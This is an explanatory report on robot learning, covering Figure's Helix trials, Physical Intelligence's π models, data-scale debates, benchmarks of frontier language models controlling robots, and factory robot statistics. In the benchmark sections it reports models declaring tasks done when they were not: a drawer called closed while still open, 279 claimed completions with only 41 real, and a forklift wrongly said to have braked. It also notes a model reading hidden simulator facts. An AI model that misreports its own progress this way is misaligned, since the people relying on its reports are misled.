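Large networks are too slow to react to a slipping cup. The first *Helix* model (2025), from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, therefore uses two networks. A slower vision-language network interprets the scene, and a small, fast one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

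A vision-language-action model is a policy trained to reproduce a demonstrator's movements, not to predict how those movements will affect objects. It may form an implicit world model in the process, but a robot that had only memorised movements for familiar kitchens would appear just as capable until it was tested in a different kitchen.

### Unfamiliar kitchens and appliances

Only about 400 hours of π0.5's training data showed mobile robots doing housework, in roughly 100 homes. The rest came from other kinds of robot, from the web and from exercises such as naming the next step of a chore. *π0.5* reports that a robot could then clean kitchens and bedrooms in entirely new homes, and that the other data were essential to this. In notes on the model, Lee says that training in 104 homes led to far better results in new homes than training in three, but that the company tested the model in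 only three homes. Lee also cites an independent test at the University of Pennsylvania in which success fell to 0% with unfamiliar glass objects and backgrounds, and adds that rewording an instruction could raise the success rate of the earlier model π0 from 0% to 100%.

Physical Intelligence's latest general model seems to be π0.7, from April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) describes "the first signs" of an ability to combine old skills in new tasks. A robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used records of this coaching, without further teleoperation, to train a network that gives the steps itself.

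After a long search of the training data, the company's researchers found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material from a public dataset. These covered parts of the task but not the whole. The search also shows how hard it has become to tell what is missing from such a model's training data.

A test with a different robot body gives a clearer result. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding laundry with a small two-armed robot, but had no folding data for two much larger industrial arms. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time when folding T-shirts with the larger arms, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Teleoperators with an average of 375 hours' experience did about equally well on their first try with those arms.

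### Three chores in thirty homes

In a larger test in September 2026, Figure took robots running its Helix 2.5 model to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. Figure had trained Helix 2.5 first on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday work, and then on chore data. For comparison, it trained a version with the same design and chore data but without Index. The test's rules come from Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), and the counts come from Figure's chart, as copied in PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026).

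| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | All four folded, corners within an inch, and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
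| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives the lower total as 9%. The robot had one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

The robot had been trained to do these chores, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places. Index also shows people doing these chores, though each makes up at most 1.9% of it. Figure ran and scored the trials itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed the results. A reporter who watched the videos for GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law* (2026) thought the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

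The comparison is good evidence that training on videos of people helps a robot, since Figure changed nothing else. But the weaker version started from random numbers, whereas π0.5 started from a network already trained on web data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Index is better than ordinary web data, or how much it would add to a model already trained on that data.

GeekPark reports that two people at rival companies criticised the results. Tony Zhao, who co-founded Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and that a robot that fails 183 times in 420 is not reliable. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, said the numbers prove that systems trained by imitation cannot generalise at all.

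Zhao's point seems right, though the whole-chore scores understate how well the robot handles single objects. If each towel had the same independent chance of success, 62% for four towels would mean 89% for one. On the same assumption, 40% for about 14 toys would mean 94% for each toy, so the chore with the lowest score may have the most reliable individual movements. Sunday reports that its model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, well above the 62% for towels, though the comparison is rough because Sunday's garments and conditions were different.

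Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow, because a robot can fail just as often in a place it knows. Measuring the effect of a new place requires comparing it with a familiar one. Figure made one such comparison, between Helix 2.5 in new homes and a version of the older Helix 02 tested in the place where it had trained. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 matched the older model's success rate with half as much data for the chore. If that holds for other chores, most of the remaining failures come from the difficulty of the work rather than the unfamiliar rooms.

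### Tests by people who did not build the robot

Companies choose their own chores, homes and rules, so their success rates don't show whose robot is best. RoboArena, a 2025 project at seven universities, tested seven general-purpose policies on the same model of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes and ran two policies on each, without knowing which was which. After more than 600 comparisons, a version of π0 ranked first, though a ranking doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to use. Some of the organisers had ties to Physical Intelligence, which developed π0, but the blind comparisons limit how much those ties could have affected the result.

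Meta's tests of π0.5, described earlier, are less encouraging. The model rarely even grasped an object when it was run on a robot and in a laboratory that its developers had not chosen.

Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence task by task in *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that developers rarely demonstrate success with new objects or places, and they cautioned against assuming it without a test. Among household chores, the exceptions were laundry folding and tidying. Robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people, which matters less if the robot can work 20 hours a day. Rivière and Denain also cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which a model with broad earlier training matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task. Broad training seemed to help, but it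 had not yet made robots dependable.

### Why physical skill lags behind

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do them without effort and underestimate their difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

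In December 2025, Physical Intelligence took up the paradox with its "Robot Olympics", a set of tasks such as unlocking a door with a key. Rivière and Denain report that its robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts, mostly with under nine hours of extra data for each task. That is very little data, so the result is compatible with the simpler explanation that robots lag because they lack data. Developers could copy trillions of words that people had written for their own reasons, but hardly anyone had a reason to record physical data such as the joint angles of a hand washing a cup.

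The size of the gap between text and robot data depends on the unit used to measure it. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Somebody reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 780 million hours, or 89,000 years, to read them. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, so the reading time for Llama 3's text was about 78,000 times as long. Generalist, another robotics company, reported 270,000 hours in late 2025, which reduces the ratio to about 2,900 to 1.

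A thousand teleoperators who each recorded 2,000 hours of data a year would need about 390 years to close the original gap. At an assumed $30 an hour, their wages would total $23 billion, not including the cost of robots, repairs and workspace.

This estimate treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of handling objects, without good reason. The gap disappears if the data is measured in bytes. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, and a camera that records one megabyte a second produces as much in 17,000 hours. But most of the camera's bytes record background, such as wallpaper. A robot probably needs varied data, since 10,000 hours of one arm folding one shirt would teach it very little about handling cups.

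### Cheaper sources of experience

Videos of people are much cheaper than teleoperation. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that the company had paid contributors $15 million and received over 16 million videos, an average of less than a dollar per video. It also says that contributors upload 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, Figure would collect 780 million hours in about 50 years, or in six months with the hundredfold increase it plans. Collecting that much usable video would take longer, because Figure discards poor and repetitive clips. Every 1,000 hours contain 373 different tasks and 116 places.

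Helix 2.5 is the best evidence that videos of people help train robots, even though the videos don't record motor commands and human hands differ from robot hands. Earlier, Figure's *Project Go-Big* reported that a robot trained only on human video had learned to walk through cluttered rooms when given spoken or written instructions. Such navigation tolerates more error than grasping, since the robot mostly has to choose a path.

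Simulation software records every force and joint angle, which video does not, and a simulated fall damages nothing. Simulation has worked best for walking and balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a body controller that learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement and from trial and error in simulation, and that replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Grid Robotics (2026), in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, cautions that controllers trained in simulation remain specialised to particular tasks and bodies. Cloth, liquids and slippery surfaces, which are all common in kitchens, are also hard to simulate accurately.

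Developers can also generate training data with a video model. In Nvidia's DreamGen project (2025), a video model produced clips of a robot doing things it had never done, and another network estimated the movements in them. A humanoid robot trained on these clips performed 22 new behaviours, although people had teleoperated it for only one pick-and-place task. But the robot may also learn the video model's mistakes about physics, which were common in the tests described in an earlier section. In Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a small world model instead generates a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the next step, and the robot tries to bring that about. The picture has to show a sensible goal, but the world model doesn't have to get the motion right.

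Only a robot's own attempts show how its hands fail. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced Recap, a method that trains on such attempts, and used it to train a model named π*0.6. One network learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing a task. An algorithm labels an action "good" if it brings the robot closer than expected, and "bad" otherwise. The policy, which chooses the robot's actions, trains on both kinds of labelled action. In operation it is given the label "good" so that it produces actions of that kind. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

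Recap produced a specialist model for each task. π0.7 later learned from the specialists' recordings, including slow and failed attempts labelled as such. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 matched the specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. This is encouraging because demonstrations contain few failures to learn from. But practice is still slow, and Zhu points out that real-world attempts are seldom cheap and easy to reset.

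### Does more data bring predictable progress?

Scaling laws predict how a model's error falls as data, size or computation grows, and they are part of the reason language-model developers could raise billions for computing power. Figure claims to have measured the first scaling law for transfer from people to a humanoid robot. It trained four models of the same size on one, two, four and eight units of Index data, and the error in predicting the next action fell with each doubling. Figure used the results from the first three models to predict the fourth's error before training it, and was off by 0.54% of the total improvement across the four, according to Infobae.

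Generalist had made a similar claim about its GEN-0 model in 2025, and that claim covered model size and computation as well as data. Both companies need investors to believe that more spending will bring better robots. GeekPark reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power.

Figure's forecast was accurate, but it covers only three doublings, and it is about errors in predicted actions, which can fall without the robot finishing more chores. Assuming failures are independent, a robot would have to cut them from about 6% of toys to 0.4% to tidy the whole living room 95% of the time. Nobody has published a curve that shows how much video a robot would need to get there. The curve for Meta's RoboJEPA approached a floor that more computation could not lower, and Figure's may do the same beyond the range Figure measured.

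### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot and a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human skill depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a woman took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and almost four times as long when her fingertips were numb.

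Brooks then argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and vision after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record sound and images. They have no comparable way to record touch. A video of someone holding an egg may look the same whether the fingers press lightly or almost hard enough to break it, so a million more such videos would not teach a robot how hard to press.

The best counterevidence comes from remote-controlled machines. For more than 20 years, surgeons operated with da Vinci robots that gave them almost no sense of force, and they learned to judge the pull on a thread by sight. Teleoperators using two-finger grippers can thread cable ties and insert batteries. By the teleoperation test described earlier, the hardware is good enough for these tasks without a sense of touch or a human-like hand, and better control could achieve a great deal with it.

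But the surgeon has spent a lifetime touching things and knows from experience what a tight thread looks like. A robot can learn some of this from teleoperation, because the recordings include how far the operator closed the gripper on the egg. Ordinary videos of people don't include such measurements, so the reply works better for teleoperation data than for the human video that Figure relies on most. Figure's three chores barely test whether a robot has learned this, since towels, toys and bedding tolerate a clumsy grip.

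Results on harder tasks give some support to both sides. Brooks's argument gives reason to doubt that a robot could turn a key in a lock without force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robot did. However, it took about five times as long as a person, and Rivière and Denain suspect it had trained on those particular locks.

Figure uses touch as well as vision. Its *Scaling Helix* describes adding force feedback, a basic sense of touch, to a robot that handles parcels. Figure's newer robot has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, and Figure says these let it pick out single pills. The videos in Index contain no touch readings, so a robot has to learn how to interpret those readings from the much smaller amount of data that robots collect with their own hands.

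## What goes wrong when a frontier language model is given a robot?

Developers trained the robots in the last section on recordings of physical tasks. A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can also control a robot without extra training. A software harness sends the model camera images and readings from the robot's joints, and the model replies with a command or a short program. A conventional controller turns the reply into motor movements, and the model then uses new camera images to decide what to do next. In October and November 2026, several research groups published tests of this arrangement, nearly all in simulation.

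### Closing a drawer

In *RoboUniverse-10K*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a small open model that had to close a drawer with a simulated arm. They had trained the model on about 17,000 recordings of GPT-6 Astra doing similar tasks. It received camera images and joint angles, and it could write and run Python programs to move the joints.

Before moving anything, the model wrote a program to calculate where the hand would be for any set of joint angles. By the 12th turn, the fingers had reached the front of the drawer. The next push moved the hand but not the drawer. The new image showed this, so the model pulled the hand back, lowered it by 5 cm to catch the front corner, and pushed again. On the 18th turn, the drawer looked closed. The model kept the hand still for two seconds, checked that the drawer had stayed shut, and ended the attempt.

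Before it was trained on Astra's recordings, the same model failed at this task. It planned 25 to 50 joint movements at a time, reached into the drawer instead of pushing its front, and reported that the drawer was closed when it was not.

A model can go wrong at any point in this loop. It may never look for a fact it needs, misread an image, choose a bad action, carry out a good one clumsily, or stop too soon. A low score does not show which of these errors occurred.

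### Scores from zero to 86%

The hardest tasks are in RoboWorld, which Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) introduce in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*. They had AI agents build simulations of physical work such as welding, titration and folding laundry. In one task, a robot has to pour between 135 and 165 ml of wine into a glass without spilling any, then stand the bottle back on its coaster.

Three frontier models completed none of RoboWorld's 25 test tasks. On 25 easier tasks, Opus 5.5 completed 32%, Astra 24% and GPT-6.1 Terra 12%. The models did best with robot arms on a fixed base. With humanoid robots they succeeded once in nine attempts, when Opus 5.5 scored a goal by making the robot kick the ball while falling over.

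The zero is hard to interpret. Aggarwal and Welleck required evidence that each interaction in a task was physically possible, sometimes with the help of artificial forces, but not that any robot could complete the whole task.

WorldLeague has 60 household tasks, and its designers checked that each could be completed. In *Benchmarking Physical Agency*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) gave 13 systems one attempt at each task. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, completed 13, but the goal of one was already met at the start, so 12 out of 59 is a fairer count. No system made any progress on 27 of those 59 tasks. In one successful kitchen delivery, Astra cleared the work area, delivered an apple, looked again, saw that the obstruction had returned, and put it away a second time.

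*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 versions of each of ten kitchen tasks. In each task, the robot has to discover a hidden fact, such as which cupboard holds an object or what is written under a mug. Astra scored highest, at 23.2%.

RoboUniverse-10K, the source of the drawer example, has 500 test tasks reconstructed from videos of real robots. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed 85.8% of them.

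*Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi, Rubik's cubes and interlocking puzzles, all of which need many steps that depend on earlier ones. The scores on these tasks are the least reliable, because Astra could read some facts, such as object positions, directly from the simulator, and 89% of its failures involved a rule or threshold that the researchers had not fully disclosed.

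The table compares the two models that appear in most of these tests. The Embodied Playground figures are for first attempts.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld, test tasks | 0% | 0% |
| WorldLeague | 13% | not tested |
| Embodied Playground | 14% | 29% |
| RoboQuest | 23% | 14% |
| RoboWorld, easier tasks | 24% | 32% |
| RoboUniverse-10K | 55% | 77% |

Astra's success rate ranges from 0% to 55% across the tests, so no single test gives a general success rate for a model with a robot. Which of the two models does better also depends on the test. Some of this may be due to their settings, because both used medium reasoning in RoboQuest and maximum reasoning in RoboUniverse-10K.

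### Stopping before looking

Liu, Majumder and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed at RoboQuest because they could not move objects or because they did not find the information they needed. They tested each skill separately in the three best models, supplying the information that the full task would have hidden. For example, if a task required opening an unfamiliar container, the instruction explained how to open it.

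Across all skills, Opus 5.5 succeeded 81% of the time, Astra 80% and GPT-6.1 Sol 72%. They turned over a cube every time and placed an object on a target at least 90% of the time, but they opened a drawer or cupboard in only 30% to 60% of attempts.

These results alone do not show that the movements are easy enough. If a task needed ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, a robot that could not retry would finish it only 11% of the time. The models can retry, and in the full tasks they opened 75% to 90% of the drawers and cupboards they tried that contained the target. Liu, Majumder and colleagues suggest that the models had adapted to the controls by then.

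The analysis of failures is stronger evidence. For each requirement a model did not meet, fixed rules identified the earliest error that the model never repaired.

| Cause | Example | Astra | Opus 5.5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Never opens the cupboard that holds the object | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Wrong decision | Sees a label but misreads it | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Execution | Drops the object on the way | 21% | 19% | 18% |
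| Side effect | Knocks over something the task needs | 13% | 7% | 12% |

When a model failed to find evidence, the drawer or box it had left unopened had typically appeared in its camera images at least five times, so vision was rarely the problem. The models also acted on guesses. In a task where a balance reveals which parcels are the odd ones, when they boxed a wrong parcel, they usually did so before any weighing could have shown whether it was odd.

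In five of the tasks, the researchers varied whether objects started in plain view. Hiding them lowered the success rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, and all the additional failures came from missing evidence. The models were no worse at handling an object once they had found it.

Poor control may still contribute indirectly. Each model had 200 decisions per task, and opening one drawer or cupboard in the full tasks took an average of between 10 and 26. A model that struggles to open the first few drawers or cupboards may run out of decisions or give up before it reaches the right one, and the rules would then count the object it never found as missing evidence. Attempts that ran out of decisions contained 19% of Sol's failures, 8% of Astra's and 1% of Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 often gave up earlier, typically with about 24 decisions left.

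Inspecting an object can also disturb the scene. Some of the mugs with labels underneath contained balls, which fell out when the robot tipped the mug to see the label. Every scene included an empty bowl that could have held the balls, but the models used it in at most 8 of 50 attempts. Four of the 38 attempts to recover a loose ball succeeded.

The models differed most in how well they learned from trial and error. One task uses a box with a chain of sliding bolts, some of which block others. With the bolts visible, Astra and Opus 5.5 both opened 94% of the longer chains. When a cover hid which bolts blocked which, Astra still succeeded 96% of the time, though it needed 120 decisions instead of 85. Opus 5.5's success rate fell to 37%, and in almost half of its failures it pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan. Astra's ability to discover rules in ARC-AGI-3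 therefore seems to carry over to at least one physical puzzle.

### Correct answers without progress

WorldLeague also tested the models with questions about each scene and what had happened in it. In 347 of the 480 attempts, the model answered every question correctly, but in 249 of those 347 (72%) it had made no progress towards the physical goal. The share without progress across all 480 attempts was 76%, so models that answered every question correctly were only slightly more likely than average to have made progress.

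A model can answer a question correctly by reporting a failure. In one task, Sol accurately said that no object had completed a valid trial. The questions therefore test whether a model understood the scene, not whether it knew how to achieve the goal.

Three WorldLeague tasks required the robot to rearrange an object using its reflection in a mirror. The chosen object reached its destination in all 24 attempts by vision-language models, but the robot also arranged it as required and left it stable in only one.

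Models often ended a task without meeting its goal. Zhou and colleagues report that models ended 279 attempts by declaring the task done, but had met the goal in only 41 of them. In RoboQuest, 27% of Astra's submissions were correct. A submission there does not always mean that the model believes it has succeeded, because it may submit whatever it has when few decisions remain. But in RoboWorld, Astra reported that the brake had stopped a forklift when the forklift had reversed into a wall.

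### Six millimetres off centre

The analysis of RoboUniverse-10K instead finds that the main weakness comes after contact. The four best models had already touched the object in about 80% of their failures.

In one task, the robot has to put a lid on a container, at most 2 mm off centre and tilted by at most 4°. GPT-6.2 Astra left the lid 6 mm off centre and tilted by 5.6°, which looked almost the same in the camera image as Opus 5.5's successful attempt.

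Another task was to press a button that can travel 3.5 mm. GPT-6.2 Astra never touched it. The other three models pressed it too far, with forces of 70 to 138 newtons, about the weight of 7 to 14 kg. The robot had no force feedback, so Rodney Brooks's argument about touch applies well, though he was criticizing systems trained on video.

The models did worst with cloth. When asked to fold a towel in half, GPT-6.2 Astra folded it diagonally and Opus 5.5 crumpled it. The four models' success rates on cloth tasks ranged from 28% to 41%.

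Much weaker models often failed at a more basic step, with nearly half of their failures coming before they had touched the object effectively or lifted it. Their success rate was at most 4% on the kinds of task that need a grasp, but 32% when they only had to press something or knock it over. Liu, Wang and colleagues infer that these models partly understood the goals but could not turn what they saw into a stable grip.

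### Why the two studies point to different weaknesses

RoboQuest seems to attribute failures to poor investigation, and RoboUniverse-10K seems to attribute them to poor control. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. In every RoboQuest task, the model has to find out a fact it isn't given, but the movements that follow often need little precision, such as dropping a cube into a bin. The RoboUniverse-10K tasks come from recorded demonstrations. Few of them seem to need a search, but some require millimetre accuracy.

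The two tests also differ in how the models control the robots. In RoboQuest, the models specify where the gripper should go and a controller works out the joint movements. In RoboUniverse-10K, they command the joints directly, so they have to write their own geometry programs and have more chances to make mistakes. In both tests, the models rely on cameras and readings of the robot's posture and can't sense force. This limitation matters much more for a small button than for a cube and a bin.

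Finally, the studies classify failures differently. RoboQuest goes by the first unrepaired error, while the 80% figure for RoboUniverse-10K reflects only when failures happened. Suppose a robot has to shelve the cup with a red mark underneath, and it shelves an unmarked cup without turning it over. RoboQuest would call this missing evidence, but RoboUniverse-10K would count it as a failure after contact, even though the robot's grip was perfect. The diagonal fold is also ambiguous, because the model may have planned it badly or lost control of the cloth.

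The findings are therefore compatible. Frontier models often investigate too little when a fact is hidden and often lack fine control when a task needs it. Neither study can show which weakness matters more for physical work in general, because that depends on how many jobs resemble the tasks in each study.

### Finding the same point in two pictures

Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, looked for more specific causes. They tested 13 models on 42 tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, and found four common types of failure.

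The simplest failure is misinterpreting the image, for example by taking an upside-down cup for an upright one. Such errors occurred in 12% to 24% of trials with older versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, but in none with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Locating a point in space is harder. Without a depth sensor, a model can do this by picking out the same point, such as the top of a cup's handle, in pictures from two cameras. The lines of sight from the cameras should cross at that point. If the model picks slightly different points, the lines miss each other and the software rejects the result. Even for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model on this measure, the software rejected 31.5% of calculations for this reason.

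The geometry was no longer difficult for the best models. Older Qwen models made errors such as reversing a coordinate conversion in 47% to 82% of their calculations, compared with 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6.1 Sol. The last type of failure is poor judgement about how to handle an object. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash, another open model, repeatedly failed to turn the wrist before grasping. Yuan and colleagues used Astra to judge whether proposed grips were reasonable, so that measurement is less certain than the others.

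Models with fewer of these errors scored higher, but this correlation does not show how much each type of error lowers the score, since newer models tend to be better at everything. A more informative experiment in the same study varied the information Astra received. Astra scored 56 out of 100, including partial credit, with depth information, 55 with only pictures and the exact position of each camera, and 31 without the camera positions. Astra can evidently reconstruct depth from several views, but it relies heavily on being given the camera positions.

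### Supplying the missing knowledge

In 11 RoboWorld simulations, Aggarwal and Welleck gave Opus 5.5 the exact state of its surroundings, as in the earlier cup example. Its average first-attempt score rose from 0.14 to 0.34, where 1 means complete success.

Poor knowledge of the current state therefore explains part of the failure, though much of the failure remained even after the model could read that state. Better perception may not explain the whole gain, because the model could see how the task would be evaluated as well as where everything was.

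In another version of the experiment, the model controlling the robot did not have this information, but it could request up to ten hints from a second model that had it. The hints contained no positions or commands. The average first score was 0.29, most of the way to the score of the model with full access.

In a separate case, Astra spent more than four hours trying to hold a towel with both grippers. Its coach suggested folding in stages with one gripper, so that the table would support most of the fabric. Astra succeeded about 40 minutes later. Its movements were good enough for the task, but it had chosen a poor method.

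A robot in a home has no coach who can see the exact state of the room, so the hints would be more useful in practice if a model could work out for itself why an action had failed. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* by Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) suggests that smaller models are bad at this. On simulated household tasks, telling them again that an action had failed helped little. Explaining the cause raised success from 22% to 28% for one model, from 20% to 27% for another and from 20% to 24% for a third, so all three still failed most of the time. These models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and frontier models may be better at diagnosing their own mistakes.

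### Newer models and better harnesses

Success rates have risen quickly between model generations. On RoboDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 19% of tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 37.5%. On RoboUniverse-10K, GPT-6 Astra completed 54.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 85.8%, both with the same harness and the maximum reasoning setting. The other tests described here did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, so their results may understate what the best models can do.

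In RoboUniverse-10K, average success was 35 to 38 percentage points higher for the two stronger frontier models than for the two weaker ones in assembly, tool use, and picking up and placing objects, but only 3 points higher in handling cloth. Better general reasoning has evidently not solved the problem of handling cloth.

The harness matters too, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. On RoboDojo, Astra completed 22.5% of tasks when the benchmark's team tested it and 46.7% with the harness of Yuan and colleagues. Their harness stores each picture together with the robot's posture at that moment, so that a model does not calculate a position from a picture taken before the robot moved. It also reports how far a movement fell short and why it stopped. However, Yuan and colleagues also clarified some instructions and allowed up to three hours per attempt, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

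### Tests on real robots

All the scores so far come from simulations. Yuan and colleagues also ran 19 tabletop tasks on a real two-armed robot, scored out of 100 with partial credit:

| System | Score | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.5 | None for these tasks |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 53.5 | None for these tasks |
| π0.5 | 47.75 | 10 hours of demonstrations per training task |
| Dream-1 | 43.5 | None for these tasks |

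Astra's lead over a vision-language-action model trained for the work is impressive, and good evidence that these abilities extend beyond simulators. But of the four systems, only Astra and Qwen had depth cameras. The researchers also designed the tasks themselves, and Astra got only 8 of 20 points in the category they called "unseen tasks". Because the tasks were new rather than repeated from a simulated benchmark, the results do not show how well simulated scores predict real ones.

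The only other real-robot result in these studies is a single demonstration in which the small model from the drawer example copied a logo onto a whiteboard with a robot arm. It first made short test strokes to find the height of the board.

None of the main comparisons includes a person working through the same cameras and commands. Such a baseline would help to interpret the scores, because a person might also overpress a button they could see but not feel. Successful reference runs in RoboQuest and WorldLeague show that their tasks are possible. However, the program that produced the RoboQuest runs could read the hidden facts, so those runs are not a fair standard for a newcomer.

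Speed is a further obstacle outside the simulator, because the real world doesn't pause while the model thinks, as it does in RoboUniverse-10K, RoboWorld, Embodied Playground and ARC-AGI-3. Thinking is also expensive. An attempt at a RoboDojo task with Astra cost $21 on average using the harness of Yuan and colleagues.

One solution is to use a frontier model to train a faster one. Aggarwal and Welleck had a model write programs for two tasks with a gift box, such as taking off the lid. The programs could read the exact state of the simulation and succeeded from 97% of 2,048 varied starting positions. After training on 1,000 of these successes, π0.5 used only camera images and joint readings, and its success rate rose from 0% to 53%. This matched the success rate of Opus 5.5 controlling the robot step by step, and π0.5 took about two minutes per task instead of 29. The researchers did not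 try the trained model on a real robot.

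## How far have AI-controlled machines entered factories, warehouses and roads?

Factories have used robots since 1961, when General Motors installed an arm called Unimate to lift hot metal parts out of a casting machine. Many factory robots still work the same way. A technician programs a path and the arm repeats it, while fixtures and conveyors put every part in the same place. The arm doesn't need to predict what a part will do, because engineers have designed the production line to remove nearly all the variation that a robot in a kitchen would have to handle.

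Official statistics don't separate robots that have learned from data and robots that follow a preset program. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counts both as industrial robots if they are reprogrammable, multipurpose arms with three or more axes. According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the working stock grew by 9% to 5 million. The last column of the table comes from the IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

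| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% | 152 |

The latest stock figures for individual countries are a year older. China had 2,027,000 working robots in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics (IFR) data reported by China Daily (2025), and Japan had 450,500, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). China therefore had over two-fifths of the world's stock, but it ranks only 19th by robots per employee. The IFR had earlier put China at 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023. The number of robots hasn't fallen since, but the new ranking uses employment data from China's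 economic census, which evidently count far more factory workers.

Most warehouse robots also depend on an orderly environment. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but many of these machines carry shelves across floors closed to people. The International Federation of Robotics counts such mobile machines as service robots. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

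### A factory with few people in it

When engineers remove enough variation, a factory needs few people. In 2012, John Markoff described in the New York Times a Philips plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, that assembled electric shavers. Its 128 robot arms worked three shifts a day all year round with the help of video cameras. One arm bent two connector wires and slipped them into holes almost too small to see. The plant had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a Philips plant in China where people assembled shavers by hand.

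The robots at Drachten took over the repeated movements, and people supervised the robots. In highly automated plants, people also clear jams, replace worn parts, investigate defects and rebuild the line when the product changes. These jobs are hard to automate because they differ each time. Setting up an automated line is also expensive, so it pays only if the factory makes very many similar products.

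The Drachten factory was running with almost no staff years before anyone built a vision-language-action model. An almost unstaffed factory is therefore weak evidence that AI can handle the physical world, since much of the intelligence is in the design of the production line.

### How many humanoids are there?

Makers of humanoid robots, which have two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, hope to automate irregular jobs without rebuilding the workplace. Estimates of 2025 shipments vary widely. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installed, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives over 18,000 shipped.

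Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ more. Smart Analytics Global put them at about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. A Chinese industry group claims that China alone shipped over 40,000, World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) reports.

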